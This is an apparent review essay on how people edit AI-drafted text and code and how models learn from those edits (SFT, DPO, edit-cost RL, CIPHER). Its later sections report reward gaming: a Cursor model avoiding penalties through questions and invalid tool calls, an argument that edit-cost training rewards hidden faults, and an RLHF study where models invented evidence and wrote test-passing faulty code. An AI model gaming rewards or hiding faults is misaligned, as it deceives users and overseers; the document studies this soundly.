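Doctors miss errors in AI-written text too. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study in which 20 primary care doctors edited AI replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately address them. A model trained on these edited replies would learn that the errors were acceptable.

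Omissions may be especially hard to catch. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that the reader has to notice something that isn't there. It can also be unclear whether an omission is an error. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions in 50 AI drafts, but when six doctors wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time. The drafts also contained one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced doctor did not.

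Review can still be valuable. *For the record* cites a study in which review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### How much does the draft shape the result?

In Liu and colleagues' study, translations edited from the same draft remained similar to each other and kept some of the draft's quality. Raters gave the average English–German machine drafts 6.45 penalty points per passage, which professional editing reduced to 3.83. The best machine drafts scored 3.30 without editing, so they were still better than the edited versions of average drafts. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier findings that post-edits lean toward the system that wrote the draft and use simpler, more uniform language than translations from scratch.

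Anchoring to a good draft can be harmless or even helpful. In a study by Zouhar and colleagues, reviewers rated the average error severity of translations that started without a draft at 0.61, compared with 0.51 across all the texts they reviewed.

Writers have more freedom with prose, but they also tend to keep what the draft says. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), 18 trained creative writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs by three LLMs. About 70% of the edits other than deletions preserved the original meaning, although the researchers call their cut-off for this fuzzy. *Beemo* (2024), a collection of machine-written texts with expert and LLM edits, likewise reports that a response's core content stays the same even when much of the wording changes.

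Neither project had comparable people write on the same subject without a draft, so these results don't show how far the draft moved the writers away from what they would have written themselves.

### What do people change in prose and code?

By the researchers' definitions, 74% of the creative writers' edits were replacements, 18% were deletions and 8% were insertions. The most common complaints were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary explanation (18%) and clichés (17%).

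It is hard to say how many of these edits were needed. Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, and one made 9.4 edits per paragraph while the others made 6.0 and 6.3. All three objected to a phrase about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but each changed it differently. One shortened it to "The numbers stared back", another deleted it, and the third wrote a new image. A few edits also added details the writer had invented, such as a character's secret about her boyfriend.

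Programmers are more likely to keep or reject a draft as a whole. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, collected 53,600 before-and-after pairs of AI-written code from 1,141 developers. The developers usually kept a piece of code almost intact or deleted it completely, and abandoned 31% of the pieces within 15 minutes. The researchers excluded versions that no longer resembled the original, so the data may understate how often developers rewrite code heavily.

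Deleting code entirely clearly signals rejection but doesn't show what was wrong with it. Leaving it intact is as ambiguous as any other empty edit. Liang and colleagues had no tests to run, so they couldn't tell which edits made the code better. They also asked current LLMs to predict the developers' final versions. The strongest models often over-edited, as people do, and undid the developers' own edits.

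An excess of edits in one direction isn't necessarily a bias. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) found that AI systems fixing software failed to make between a quarter and a third of the deletions that developers made, even on tasks that every system solved. If AI-written code regularly contains too much, even unbiased editors would delete more than they add.

Clinicians' edits can make AI-drafted notes longer or shorter. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 AI drafts and deleted 2,274. In the work that *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* builds on, the final notes were slightly shorter than the drafts. The drafting tools, settings and purpose of the notes all differ, so the direction measured in one clinic may not hold in another.

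### Do expertise, draft quality and fatigue matter?

In Minder and colleagues' study, translators left 37% of the wrong passages unchanged, compared with 19% for NLP researchers, who knew the subject. The translators probably lacked the technical knowledge to spot some errors, though their training to make only necessary changes may also explain part of the difference. The researchers may have had an unusual advantage if they were editing their own abstracts, and with only four translators, individual habits could account for some of the gap.

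People generally edit worse drafts more, though not always enough. In the same study, the researchers made 13.8 edits per 100 words to drafts from the best of the three translation systems and 24.4 to drafts from the worst, while the translators' edits rose only from 7.1 to 10.6. The translators' final versions were also worse when the drafts were worse.

The creative writers made an average of 10.2 edits to paragraphs they rated 2 out of 10, and 2.4 to those they rated 10. But they rated the drafts after editing them, so making many edits may have led them to give a lower rating. They cut unnecessary explanation about equally often whatever rating they gave. The models may add it even to good paragraphs, or the writers may habitually cut it.

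There is little evidence on fatigue. Sarti and colleagues found that translators' editing times changed little as they worked through the texts, but editing times don't show whether the translators missed more errors. Kreutzer and colleagues' experiment used a fixed order, so the effects of fatigue can't be separated from those of the change of method.

### Does the bias depend on the size and direction of an edit?

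These studies measure edits in different ways, and some have no measure of direction at all.

| Study | Size | Direction | Judge of whether edits were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Share of words changed | Not measured | None for individual edits |
| Zouhar and colleagues | Similarity of draft and edited version | Words inserted, deleted or replaced | Second-round reviewers, by sentence |
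| Liu and colleagues | Similarity, and whether a passage changed | Not measured | Expert raters, by passage |
| Minder and colleagues | Edits per 100 words | Not measured | Annotators, by error |
| Sarti and colleagues | Share of text changed | Not measured | Planted errors, and raters for a sample |
| *Can AI writing be salvaged?* | Characters changed | Text inserted, deleted or replaced | The writers' own ratings |
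| Liang and colleagues | Share of AI code remaining and of new code | Code added or removed | None |

None of these studies reports how often edits of a given size or direction were right. People change things needlessly and miss errors in fluent text, but we don't know whether a ten-word rewrite is more trustworthy than a one-word fix, or a deletion more than an addition. Forecasting researchers can answer the equivalent questions by sorting edits by size and direction and comparing them with sales. Minder and colleagues' annotations could support a similar comparison if someone also recorded the length of each edit and whether it added or removed text. None of the studies measures whether edits shift meaning in a particular direction, such as toward caution or formality.

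## How do models learn from edits?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tell Ana Ortiz that a meeting has moved to Thursday. The model drafts "Dear Ms Ortiz, I am writing to let you know that the meeting has moved to Tuesday." The user changes this to "Hi Ana, the meeting has moved to Thursday." A developer can turn this edit into four kinds of training signal, each of which keeps a different part of it.

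In the formulas below, x is the request, y is the draft, y′ is the edited version, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y in response to x.

### Four signals from one email

Supervised fine-tuning treats the edited version as a target text. It adjusts the model to minimize

−log π(y′ | x) = −Σₖ log π(y′ₖ | x, y′₁ … y′ₖ₋₁)

where y′ₖ is the k-th token (a word or part of a word) of the edited version. If the model gives "Hi" a 2% probability as the first word, that word adds 3.9 to the loss. Raising the probability to 50% cuts this to 0.7. The draft doesn't appear in the formula, so the model would learn the same thing if the user had written the email from scratch.

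Direct preference optimization uses both texts. Its loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )

π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, so each ratio measures how much more probable training has made a text. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. A smaller constant β lets the model move further from π_ref.

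Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the edited email while halving that of the draft, the loss falls to 0.22. It falls just as far if the edited email becomes half as probable and the draft an eighth as probable. DPO makes the edited email more probable relative to the draft, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will write the edited email.

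Cost-based training keeps only the size of the edit. The user deleted nine words and replaced three, so the edit distance is 12, or 0.71 per word of the draft. The developer first trains a predictor f to estimate the cost c of any draft, by minimizing the average of (f(x, y) − c)². Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its own outputs, then minimizes the average of

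f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from π_ref. In the email, 11 of the 12 changes made the tone less formal and one corrected the day, so the stiff opening counts against the model 11 times as much as the wrong day.

A language model can also compare the two emails and describe what the user seems to want, such as "short, informal emails". The developer adds this description to later prompts without changing the model.

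| Signal | What the email becomes | If the user changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Target text (SFT) | The edited version, to reproduce | The draft becomes the target |
| Preferred pair (DPO) | The edited version over the draft | No signal, because the texts are identical |
| Edit cost | 12 changes | A cost of zero |
| Written description | "Short, informal emails" | The current description stays |

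The last column can matter a lot. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) used two collections of machine translations. Editors had left 57% of the drafts unchanged in one collection and only 6% in the other. DPO learns nothing from unchanged drafts, while SFT uses them all as correct translations.

### Why can edits count as preferences?

DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which every text has a score and the probability that people prefer one text to another is the sigmoid of the difference in their scores. Normally a language model writes both texts independently and a person chooses between them. With edits, the person writes one text after seeing the other, so the Bradley-Terry model might not apply.

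Misra and colleagues prove that it does apply if users satisfy what the paper calls the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

The left side compares the probability that a user turns y into y′ with the probability of the reverse edit. The right side compares how often an ideal model, π*, would write each text. If the ideal model would write the informal email four times as often as the formal one, users must be four times as likely to turn the formal email into the informal one as the reverse.

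The ideal model has a precise meaning:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(−c(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where c(x, y) is the expected cost of the user's edits to y, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the original model, reweighted toward drafts that users change less. If users' edits are biased, this "ideal" may be the wrong target.

The link to Bradley-Terry takes two steps. The data can contain a given pair of texts because the model wrote y and the user changed it to y′, or because the model wrote y′ and the user changed it to y. The share of such pairs in which y′ is the edited version is therefore

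π_ref(y | x) q(y′ | x, y) / [π_ref(y | x) q(y′ | x, y) + π_ref(y′ | x) q(y | x, y′)]

The balance equation lets us replace the two q terms with π* terms. Inserting the formula for π* then cancels π_ref and leaves

σ( [c(x, y) − c(x, y′)] / β )

This is a Bradley-Terry preference for the text that needs less editing. (The paper's final line omits the division by β.) If the formal email has an expected cost of 0.7, the informal one 0.1, and β is 0.3, the informal email will be the edited version in 88% of the pairs.

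The balance equation is hard to check with real data because it compares edits in both directions between two texts, and people will almost never edit one long text into another and also edit the second back into the first.

### What does one round of editing achieve?

Misra and colleagues also assume that, whatever the draft, the user has at least a probability γ of producing the ideal model's most likely response. Together with the balance equation, this gives a contraction lemma:

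‖q∘π − π*‖ ≤ (1 − γ) ‖π − π*‖

Here q∘π is the distribution of edited versions when π writes the drafts. The bars denote total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of texts. If γ is 0.25, editing closes at least a quarter of the gap between the model and the ideal.

The proof relies on two facts. First, if the ideal model wrote the drafts, editing would not change the distribution, because edits from any text to another would exactly balance edits in the other direction. Second, whatever the draft, editing produces the same best response with probability at least γ, so this shared probability can't contribute to the gap.

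Based on the lemma, a developer could repeatedly train on edits, release the updated model and collect new edits. Under the paper's assumptions, the total excess cost over T interactions grows only slightly faster than √T, so the excess per interaction shrinks toward zero. Each round needs more edits than the one before, about 1.8 times as many if γ is 0.25.

### When is each signal best?

Three theorems in the same paper give a number of edits sufficient to bring each method within error ε of the ideal model. The table leaves out constant factors.

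| Signal | Edits needed | Error that more edits may not remove | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | log(\|Π\|/δ) / ε² | Up to about (1 − γ)D | Users fix nearly everything, or the model is already close to ideal |
| DPO | C log(\|Π\|/δ) / (β² σ′(−V)² ε²) | None | Users fix only part of the draft, and the pairs cover the relevant alternatives |
| Edit cost | [log(\|Π\|/δ) + K² d log(\|F\|/δ)] / ε² | None | The other two do badly, but cost is easy to predict |

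\|Π\| is the number of candidate models, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and D is the distance between the original model and the ideal. C is large when the pairs in the data give little information about the comparisons that matter. V limits how far training can move the model, and σ′ is the slope of σ. For the cost method, \|F\| is the number of candidate cost predictors, d measures how complex they are, and K is large if the ideal model favours texts that the original model rarely produces.

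SFT copies the edited versions, which may be only partway to the ideal, so more data may not remove its error. DPO needs only the direction of the improvement, so partial edits do less harm. But the amount of data its guarantee requires rises steeply with V, increasing almost 900-fold as V goes from 1 to 5.

The cost theorem is the only one of the three that doesn't need the balance equation. But its proof uses a pessimistic cost predictor, which takes the highest cost consistent with the data and is generally impractical to compute.

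### Does the theory match experiments?

Misra and colleagues tested SFT and DPO on two tasks, summarizing documents and writing emails from notes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, wrote the drafts. Qwen 3 32B, a larger one, simulated the user and edited the drafts to fit a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points" and "brief", which varied by document type.

A "strong" user applied every preference on the list, and a "weak" user applied a random selection of them. For each type of user, the team collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. They then measured how much a strong user changed the trained model's drafts across 200 new documents.

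The experiment also included two combinations of methods. One minimizes the DPO loss plus a multiple of the SFT loss. The other trains several models separately and chooses among them during use. For each new document, it picks the model whose average cost so far, minus a bonus for models tried less often, is lowest.

The table gives the mean number of changes per word of the draft, which can exceed 1.

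| Method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, SFT on summaries nearly halved the cost with full edits but barely helped with partial ones. DPO did better than SFT with partial edits, but the SFT result varied so much between three runs that the difference could be chance.

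The theory doesn't explain why DPO trained on full edits produced worse summaries than the original model. The team noticed that models trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the team cut off long repetitions before scoring. On emails, DPO beat SFT with both kinds of edits, so full edits don't always favour SFT.

Combining the losses gave by far the best summaries but was no better than DPO on emails. Choosing between models was rarely the best option, but its largest gap to the best method was slightly smaller than any other method's. The researchers didn't test the cost-based method, because it was hard to implement.

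The users in this experiment were all language models. The results were similar when the team replaced Qwen with Llama 3.3 70B for testing, but Llama is a language model too. The weak user also skipped preferences at random, whereas people tend to miss particular kinds of error, such as a swapped number in a fluent sentence. The experiment therefore tests the effect of incomplete edits, but not of systematically biased ones.

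### SFT can make the faulty draft more likely

Berger and colleagues tested these methods on human edits. They trained a language model on 7,000 English–German and 9,290 English–Russian translations, each with a machine draft and a person's correction. They then measured how training changed the average probability per token of the drafts and the corrections.

In German, SFT raised the probability of the corrections, but also of the faulty drafts, which the model had never seen. In Russian, the drafts' probability rose more than the corrections' did. The researchers attribute this to a draft and its correction being so similar that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other.

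They compared SFT with identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO whose loss is

( log [π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − 1/(2β) )²

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the texts widens, while IPO's is lowest when the gap is 1/(2β). The table shows how often each model gave the correction a higher probability than the draft, and how its translations scored out of 100 on an automatic metric.

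| Training | Correction more probable, German | Correction more probable, Russian | Quality, German | Quality, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 59.5% | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| SFT | 61.7% | 57.2% | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| IPO | 68.3% | 62.3% | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| SFT, then IPO | 69.9% | 63.0% | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| SFT, then both losses together | 69.3% | 68.4% | 97.6 | 94.8 |

The drop from 59.5% to 57.2% after SFT in Russian is small enough to be due to chance, but SFT clearly didn't teach the model to prefer the corrections. IPO alone did badly in Russian because the original model often translated its instructions instead of the sentence, and making a correction more probable than a draft helps little if the model is unlikely to write either.

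SFT followed by preference training worked best in both languages, and its translations scored better on this metric than the human corrections (97.0 and 93.8). The researchers had used a smaller version of the same metric to decide when to stop training, which may have inflated the scores, but combining the methods also scored better on a separate metric. Because the edits came from people, this experiment is stronger evidence for combining signals than the one with simulated users.

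SFT also trains a model to reproduce content that it had no way of knowing. Jeong and colleagues trained three small models on hospital summaries, with edits that another LLM simulated from real clinicians' notes. For one model, SFT on the edited summaries raised a score for matching the clinicians' medical terms from 0.25 to 0.38, but lowered its accuracy score from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale of 1 to 5. When the team first undid the edits that the patient's earlier records didn't support, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy.

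### Learning a description of the user's taste

Training a separate model for every user is expensive, so *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) keeps the model fixed and learns a written description of what each user wants. Its framework, PRELUDE, assumes a user's edits are driven by hidden preferences that vary with context. For example, the same person may write informally to friends and formally to colleagues. The goal is to minimize total edit distance over all the user's requests.

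Their algorithm for doing this, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. It finds the past requests most similar to the new one and retrieves the description stored with each.
2. An LLM merges these descriptions into one, and the model uses it to write a draft.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edit is larger than a set threshold, the LLM infers a preference that would explain it, and CIPHER stores this new description. Otherwise it stores the description it has just used.

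The user can read the description and correct it. If CIPHER inferred from the email to Ana that the user always wants informal greetings, the user could change the description to "informal with close colleagues". The effect of SFT or DPO on a model's weights is harder to inspect.

GPT-4 simulated the user in the main experiment, with 200 documents per task. CIPHER's best versions reduced the total edit distance from 48,269 to 32,974 tokens for summaries and from 31,103 to 8,391 for emails. When the model received the true preferences, the totals were only 6,573 and 1,851, so CIPHER could still improve a lot, especially on summaries. Learning one description for all contexts made summaries worse than no learning.

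The descriptions were often wrong. For the version with the lowest edit distance on summaries, the inferred description was closest to the correct one of five preference sets only 48% of the time. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

In a small test, seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the best competing method's in 73% of the pairs. Three people also edited some of CIPHER's summaries, but the researchers told them which preferences to apply, so their edits didn't test whether CIPHER could learn a real person's taste.

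Letting users correct the descriptions might help less than it seems. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) asked 50 people when they would want help drafting emails. Predictions based on what they said mattered to them were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on their choices. People may know their taste in prose better than they know when they want help, but the study is a reason to test their corrections before relying on them.

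### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people. The model and the people edited summaries for a particular audience, such as children watching television. The system learned either from examples of past edits or from a running list of inferred preferences.

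With the simulated user, both methods needed only one edit to beat a system that learned nothing, but they did not improve after that. With people, learning from examples produced no significant improvement. The list of preferences seemed to help, but the researchers distrust this result because all the participants in that group mostly deleted sentences.

GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made its preferences easier to infer. Its edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. It also revised drafts so readily that the researchers, like Gao and colleagues, first had to ask it whether the draft needed any changes.

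The study suggests that results from simulated users are too optimistic. It doesn't show that CIPHER fails with people, because the human sample was small and the study left out CIPHER's search for similar past requests. Some newer methods rely less on edits. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes PROSE, a successor to CIPHER that infers richer preferences from samples the user provides.

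### Training coding assistants on edits

Companies already train coding assistants on what developers do with their suggestions. GitHub built a model to suggest a programmer's next edit and first trained it on code changes that developers had submitted for review. That version was too cautious and performed worse than an ordinary LLM. The submitted changes showed only finished work, without the intermediate steps or the moments when the right choice was to change nothing.

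GitHub then recorded volunteers' editing sessions, and SFT on these gave much better results. But SFT showed the model only good edits, so GitHub added reinforcement learning, with another LLM judging the suggestions. In the November 2025 release, developers accepted suggestions at a 26.5% higher rate than before. The model also showed 24.5% fewer suggestions, so some of the gain may have come from withholding doubtful ones.

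Liang and colleagues trained six small models to predict a developer's final code from the AI's version and the developer's first edit. On 15 test problems, the small models changed an average of 1.5 lines unnecessarily, compared with 3.5 for much larger models without this training. But the best small model scored 0.53 out of 1 for correctness, below the best large model's 0.71. In 26% of their errors, the small models made no further changes after the developer's first edit, so training may have led them to make too few changes.

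Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a signal closer to how much users edit the output. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. In a comparative test with real users, the model's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

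The model also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. It couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The team noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. A writing assistant that learns only from edit distance could similarly learn to leave out anything a user might change.

The amount of editing also depends on who is editing. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company and found that developers with a history of accepting suggestions were more likely to accept new ones. Even for the same person, the amount of editing can be a poor guide to quality. In Gröner and Chiou's experiment, people made larger edits to summaries they considered less suitable, but the correlation was only −0.32.

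## What does a model learn from biased edits?

When a developer keeps retraining a model on people's edits, the model moves toward drafts that people, on average, leave unchanged. Those drafts are about right if people's errors are random, but they can be wrong if the errors are systematic. In that case, retraining can make an accurate model worse even when every edit improves the draft.

### Where retraining on numbers settles

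The following derivation is an original illustration, not a published result. A forecasting model gives the same draft, s, to all products with identical inputs, but their correct values, t, differ. Planners have information about each product that is missing from those inputs, so they can tell whether its draft is too low or too high. They make a share k₊ of the needed correction when the draft is too low and a share k₋ when it is too high, and a share above 1 overshoots t.

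Write (t − s)⁺ for the needed upward correction, which is zero if the draft is not too low, and (s − t)⁺ for the needed downward one. The edited version is

h = s + k₊(t − s)⁺ − k₋(s − t)⁺

The developer trains the model to predict h with the smallest squared error. Because the model can't tell these products apart, its new draft is the average edited version:

s_new = s + k₊E[(t − s)⁺] − k₋E[(s − t)⁺]

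Planners then edit the new drafts, and the developer retrains again. The draft stops moving when the average edit is zero:

k₊E[(t − s)⁺] = k₋E[(s − t)⁺]

The solution is an expectile of t. At the mean, the average distance to values above equals the average distance to values below, counting zero for values on the other side. The expectile at level τ balances the same two averages with weights τ and 1 − τ, so it is the number e for which τE[(t − e)⁺] = (1 − τ)E[(e − t)⁺]. Here τ = k₊/(k₊ + k₋), so the model learns the mean only if the shares k₊ and k₋ are equal.

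Suppose t is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the shares are k₊ = 1.5 and k₋ = 0.5. The first draft is 100, which is right on average.

| | Draft | Average error of the draft | Average error of the edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| After one round | 108.0 | 17.2 | 8.6 |
| After two rounds | 108.6 | 17.4 | 8.7 |
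| Final value | 108.7 | 17.5 | 8.7 |

At 108.7, the needed corrections average 4.4 upward and 13.1 downward. Planners make 1.5 times the needed upward correction and half the needed downward correction, so their edits average 6.5 in each direction and cancel out.

Every edit in this example halves the draft's error but leaves the forecast too high, because upward edits go too far and downward edits don't go far enough. The edits improve the forecasts despite this bias because they draw on the planners' knowledge of each product. The model's inputs don't include that knowledge, so averaging over the edits removes it and keeps the bias.

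Checking that each edit improved the draft would therefore not help. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a deployed system that learns from support staff's edits to AI-written notes. Since some edits don't improve the notes, an LLM and human reviewers compare each note before and after editing, and only clear improvements become training data. This keeps out harmful edits, but all the planners' edits above would pass this check.

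The size of the shift depends on the ratio of the two shares and on how much t varies. A ratio of 2 moves the model by 0.28 standard deviations of t, and a ratio of 3 moves it by 0.44. Planners who made only 30% of upward corrections and 10% of downward ones would also move the model to 108.7, but more slowly. The shift is largest where the model lacks the most information that planners have, because t then varies most among products with the same model inputs. If the model had all the planners' information, t would not vary among those products, and the shift would disappear.

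For the manufacturers in the four-company study, the median errors before and after editing imply shares of roughly 2.0 upward and 0.8 downward. With those shares, a retrained model's outputs would shift up by about a third of a standard deviation. This estimate is rough because the derivation assumes that no edits go in the wrong direction, and many of these did.

### Which errors do fresh edits remove?

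If the shares are equal, each round leaves a fraction 1 − k of the model's average error. A model that starts 20 units too low, with planners who make half of every needed correction, will be 10 units low after one round, then 5, then 2.5. If k is more than 2, the error grows. The error keeps shrinking in this example only if planners edit each new version. The first batch of edits contains only half the correction, so a model trained on it repeatedly ends up 10 units low. Misra and colleagues' theorem on supervised fine-tuning has a leftover error for the same reason.

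In coactive learning theory, partial corrections also slow learning without preventing it. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) calls feedback "α-informative" if it closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the model's output and the best one. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to text edits, which must improve the draft but don't have to make it ideal.

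*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) gives a bound for a robot that learns from people's improvements to its movements. After T rounds, its expected average shortfall from the best movements is at most

2C‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1/αT) Σ ξₜ

C and w* describe the task and the user's preferences, and ξₜ is how far the expected feedback in round t falls short of the promised improvement. If α is halved, the first term takes four times as many rounds to reach the same level, but it still shrinks toward zero. The second term doesn't shrink if feedback keeps falling short by the same amount.

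The planners' edits don't meet this condition, even though each closes half the gap, because the theory measures quality given only the context that the model sees. A forecast that a planner raised because of news about one product would be a bad forecast for other products that look the same to the model. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a developer whose editors know more than the model.

Learning from edits is also limited when people leave small errors unfixed. Suppose planners ignore any error of 5 units or less and halve larger ones. If a product's sales are predictable and the model's forecasts start 20 units too high, retraining reduces the error to 10 units and then to 5, where it stays because planners stop editing. Ignoring small errors does less harm when the correct values vary widely, because many individual forecasts are still more than 5 units too high or too low, and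 planners edit those.

However, unequal margins cause a lasting shift. In the example with a mean of 100, if planners perfectly correct forecasts that are more than 5 units too low but correct high forecasts only when they are more than 15 units too high, the model's forecasts end up about 1.8 units too high.

With text, training on edits changes which kinds of mistakes a model makes, because reviewers catch some kinds more often than others. Suppose 10% of drafts contain a wrong date and 10% contain two swapped numbers. Reviewers catch 90% of the wrong dates but only one in six of the swaps, the same proportion of translators who caught the swap that Sarti and colleagues planted. If the model learns to reproduce the edited versions exactly, then after two rounds of editing and training, 0.1% of drafts contain a wrong date and 6.9% contain a swap. The model makes far fewer mistakes than before,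 but almost all of them are swaps.

### What if editors favour longer text?

Bias toward a trait such as length has a similar effect on text. Suppose editors follow the balance equation except that they also favour longer text, so that

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = [π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)] · exp(λ[length(y′) − length(y)])

where π* is still the ideal model and λ measures the strength of the bias. Now define a new target:

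π_λ(y | x) = π*(y | x) · exp(λ · length(y)) / Z_λ(x)

Dividing π_λ(y′ | x) by π_λ(y | x) cancels the normalizing constant Z_λ(x) and leaves the right side of the previous equation. The biased editors therefore satisfy the balance equation exactly, but for the tilted target π_λ instead of π*.

The contraction lemma then applies to π_λ, as long as editors have some minimum chance of producing its most likely response. Each round of edits brings the model closer to the tilted target, so more data makes the model match the editors' bias more closely. This argument is another original illustration, based on Misra and colleagues' assumptions.

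If the lengths of the ideal model's emails are normally distributed with a mean of 100 words and a standard deviation of 20, the tilt raises the mean by λ × 20², which is 8 words when λ = 0.02. Two equally good emails of 100 and 150 words should be equally likely, but when the trained model writes one of the two, it would write the longer one 73% of the time.

DPO can exaggerate the tilt. With unlimited, varied pairs, it recovers π_λ only if the constant β in its loss is 1. At β = 0.1, it makes every difference between π_λ and the original model, including the tilt, ten times as large on a logarithmic scale.

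The argument works for any trait with a score, such as formality or caution, but only if there is a score at which editors would stop changing the draft. If they add a sentence to every draft, however long, training on their edits would lengthen the drafts every round.

### Why does edit cost reward hidden faults?

A fault adds to a draft's edit cost only if the user notices it. The expected cost of a draft is roughly

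p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + the cost of unnecessary edits

where pᵢ is the probability that the user notices fault i, and wᵢ is the number of words they change to fix it.

Suppose one draft has a clumsy phrase that 90% of users notice and fix by changing four words. Another has two swapped numbers, which one user in six notices and fixes by changing two words. Users change an average of 3.6 words in the first draft and 0.33 in the second, so training the model to reduce edits favours the draft with the wrong numbers. If β, which limits how far this training can move the model, is 3, training multiplies the probability of the draft with the wrong numbers, relative to the clumsy one, by about three.

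A model can reduce the penalty from edits by removing faults or by making them harder to notice. Lowering the chance that users notice a fault from 90% to 30% reduces the penalty as much as removing two thirds of such faults.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't give a model the same incentive to hide faults as reinforcement learning does, because it only trains the model to copy texts that people have already accepted. The model still learns the faults those people missed. Reinforcement learning tries new outputs and reinforces those that people edit little, so the model can learn to hide faults in ways that appear in none of the edited texts.

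Coding assistants in real products provide some evidence that models exploit gaps in what developers measure. Jackson and colleagues found that their model, which avoided risky edits by asking questions, also learned to make invalid tool requests on tasks it was likely to fail. The team had been discarding examples with invalid requests, so the model was not penalised for these failures. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on how often programmers accept suggestions can favour many short, simple ones. An early version of GitHub's model trained with reinforcement learning instead made overly long suggestions with too many comments.

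Neither company reports whether its model learned to hide errors from users. The closest experiments used ratings rather than edits. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward approximates human judgments. People then had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program it had written.

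People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs after the models were trained, depending on the setup, but the outputs were hardly more correct. People also approved wrong answers more often. That rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one setup with stories and by 18.3 points for programs. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

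ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found that the training code in this experiment cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It also found that the reward model's input didn't include the story, so the model could reward arguments for being persuasive but not for being correct.

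The critics fixed these problems in one of the setups and switched to a newer language model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Before these changes, the model had earned higher rewards while becoming less accurate. The critics did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, though they found that its code also cut off about a third of the prompts. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is in normal training.

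The critique weakens the case that RLHF generally makes models more misleading. It also suggests that the danger is greatest when whoever judges the output can't check it against the source. An editor who corrects a fluent translation without comparing it with the original is in much the same position, so there is reason to expect the problem with edits too. But nobody has yet trained a model on how much people edit its outputs and counted the faults they missed.

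### What happens after many rounds?

People can also steer a model by choosing among its outputs, and a small bias in their choices can keep growing. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly retraining on the outputs people select maximizes the expected reward by their standards, so if they favour longer outputs, the model will too.

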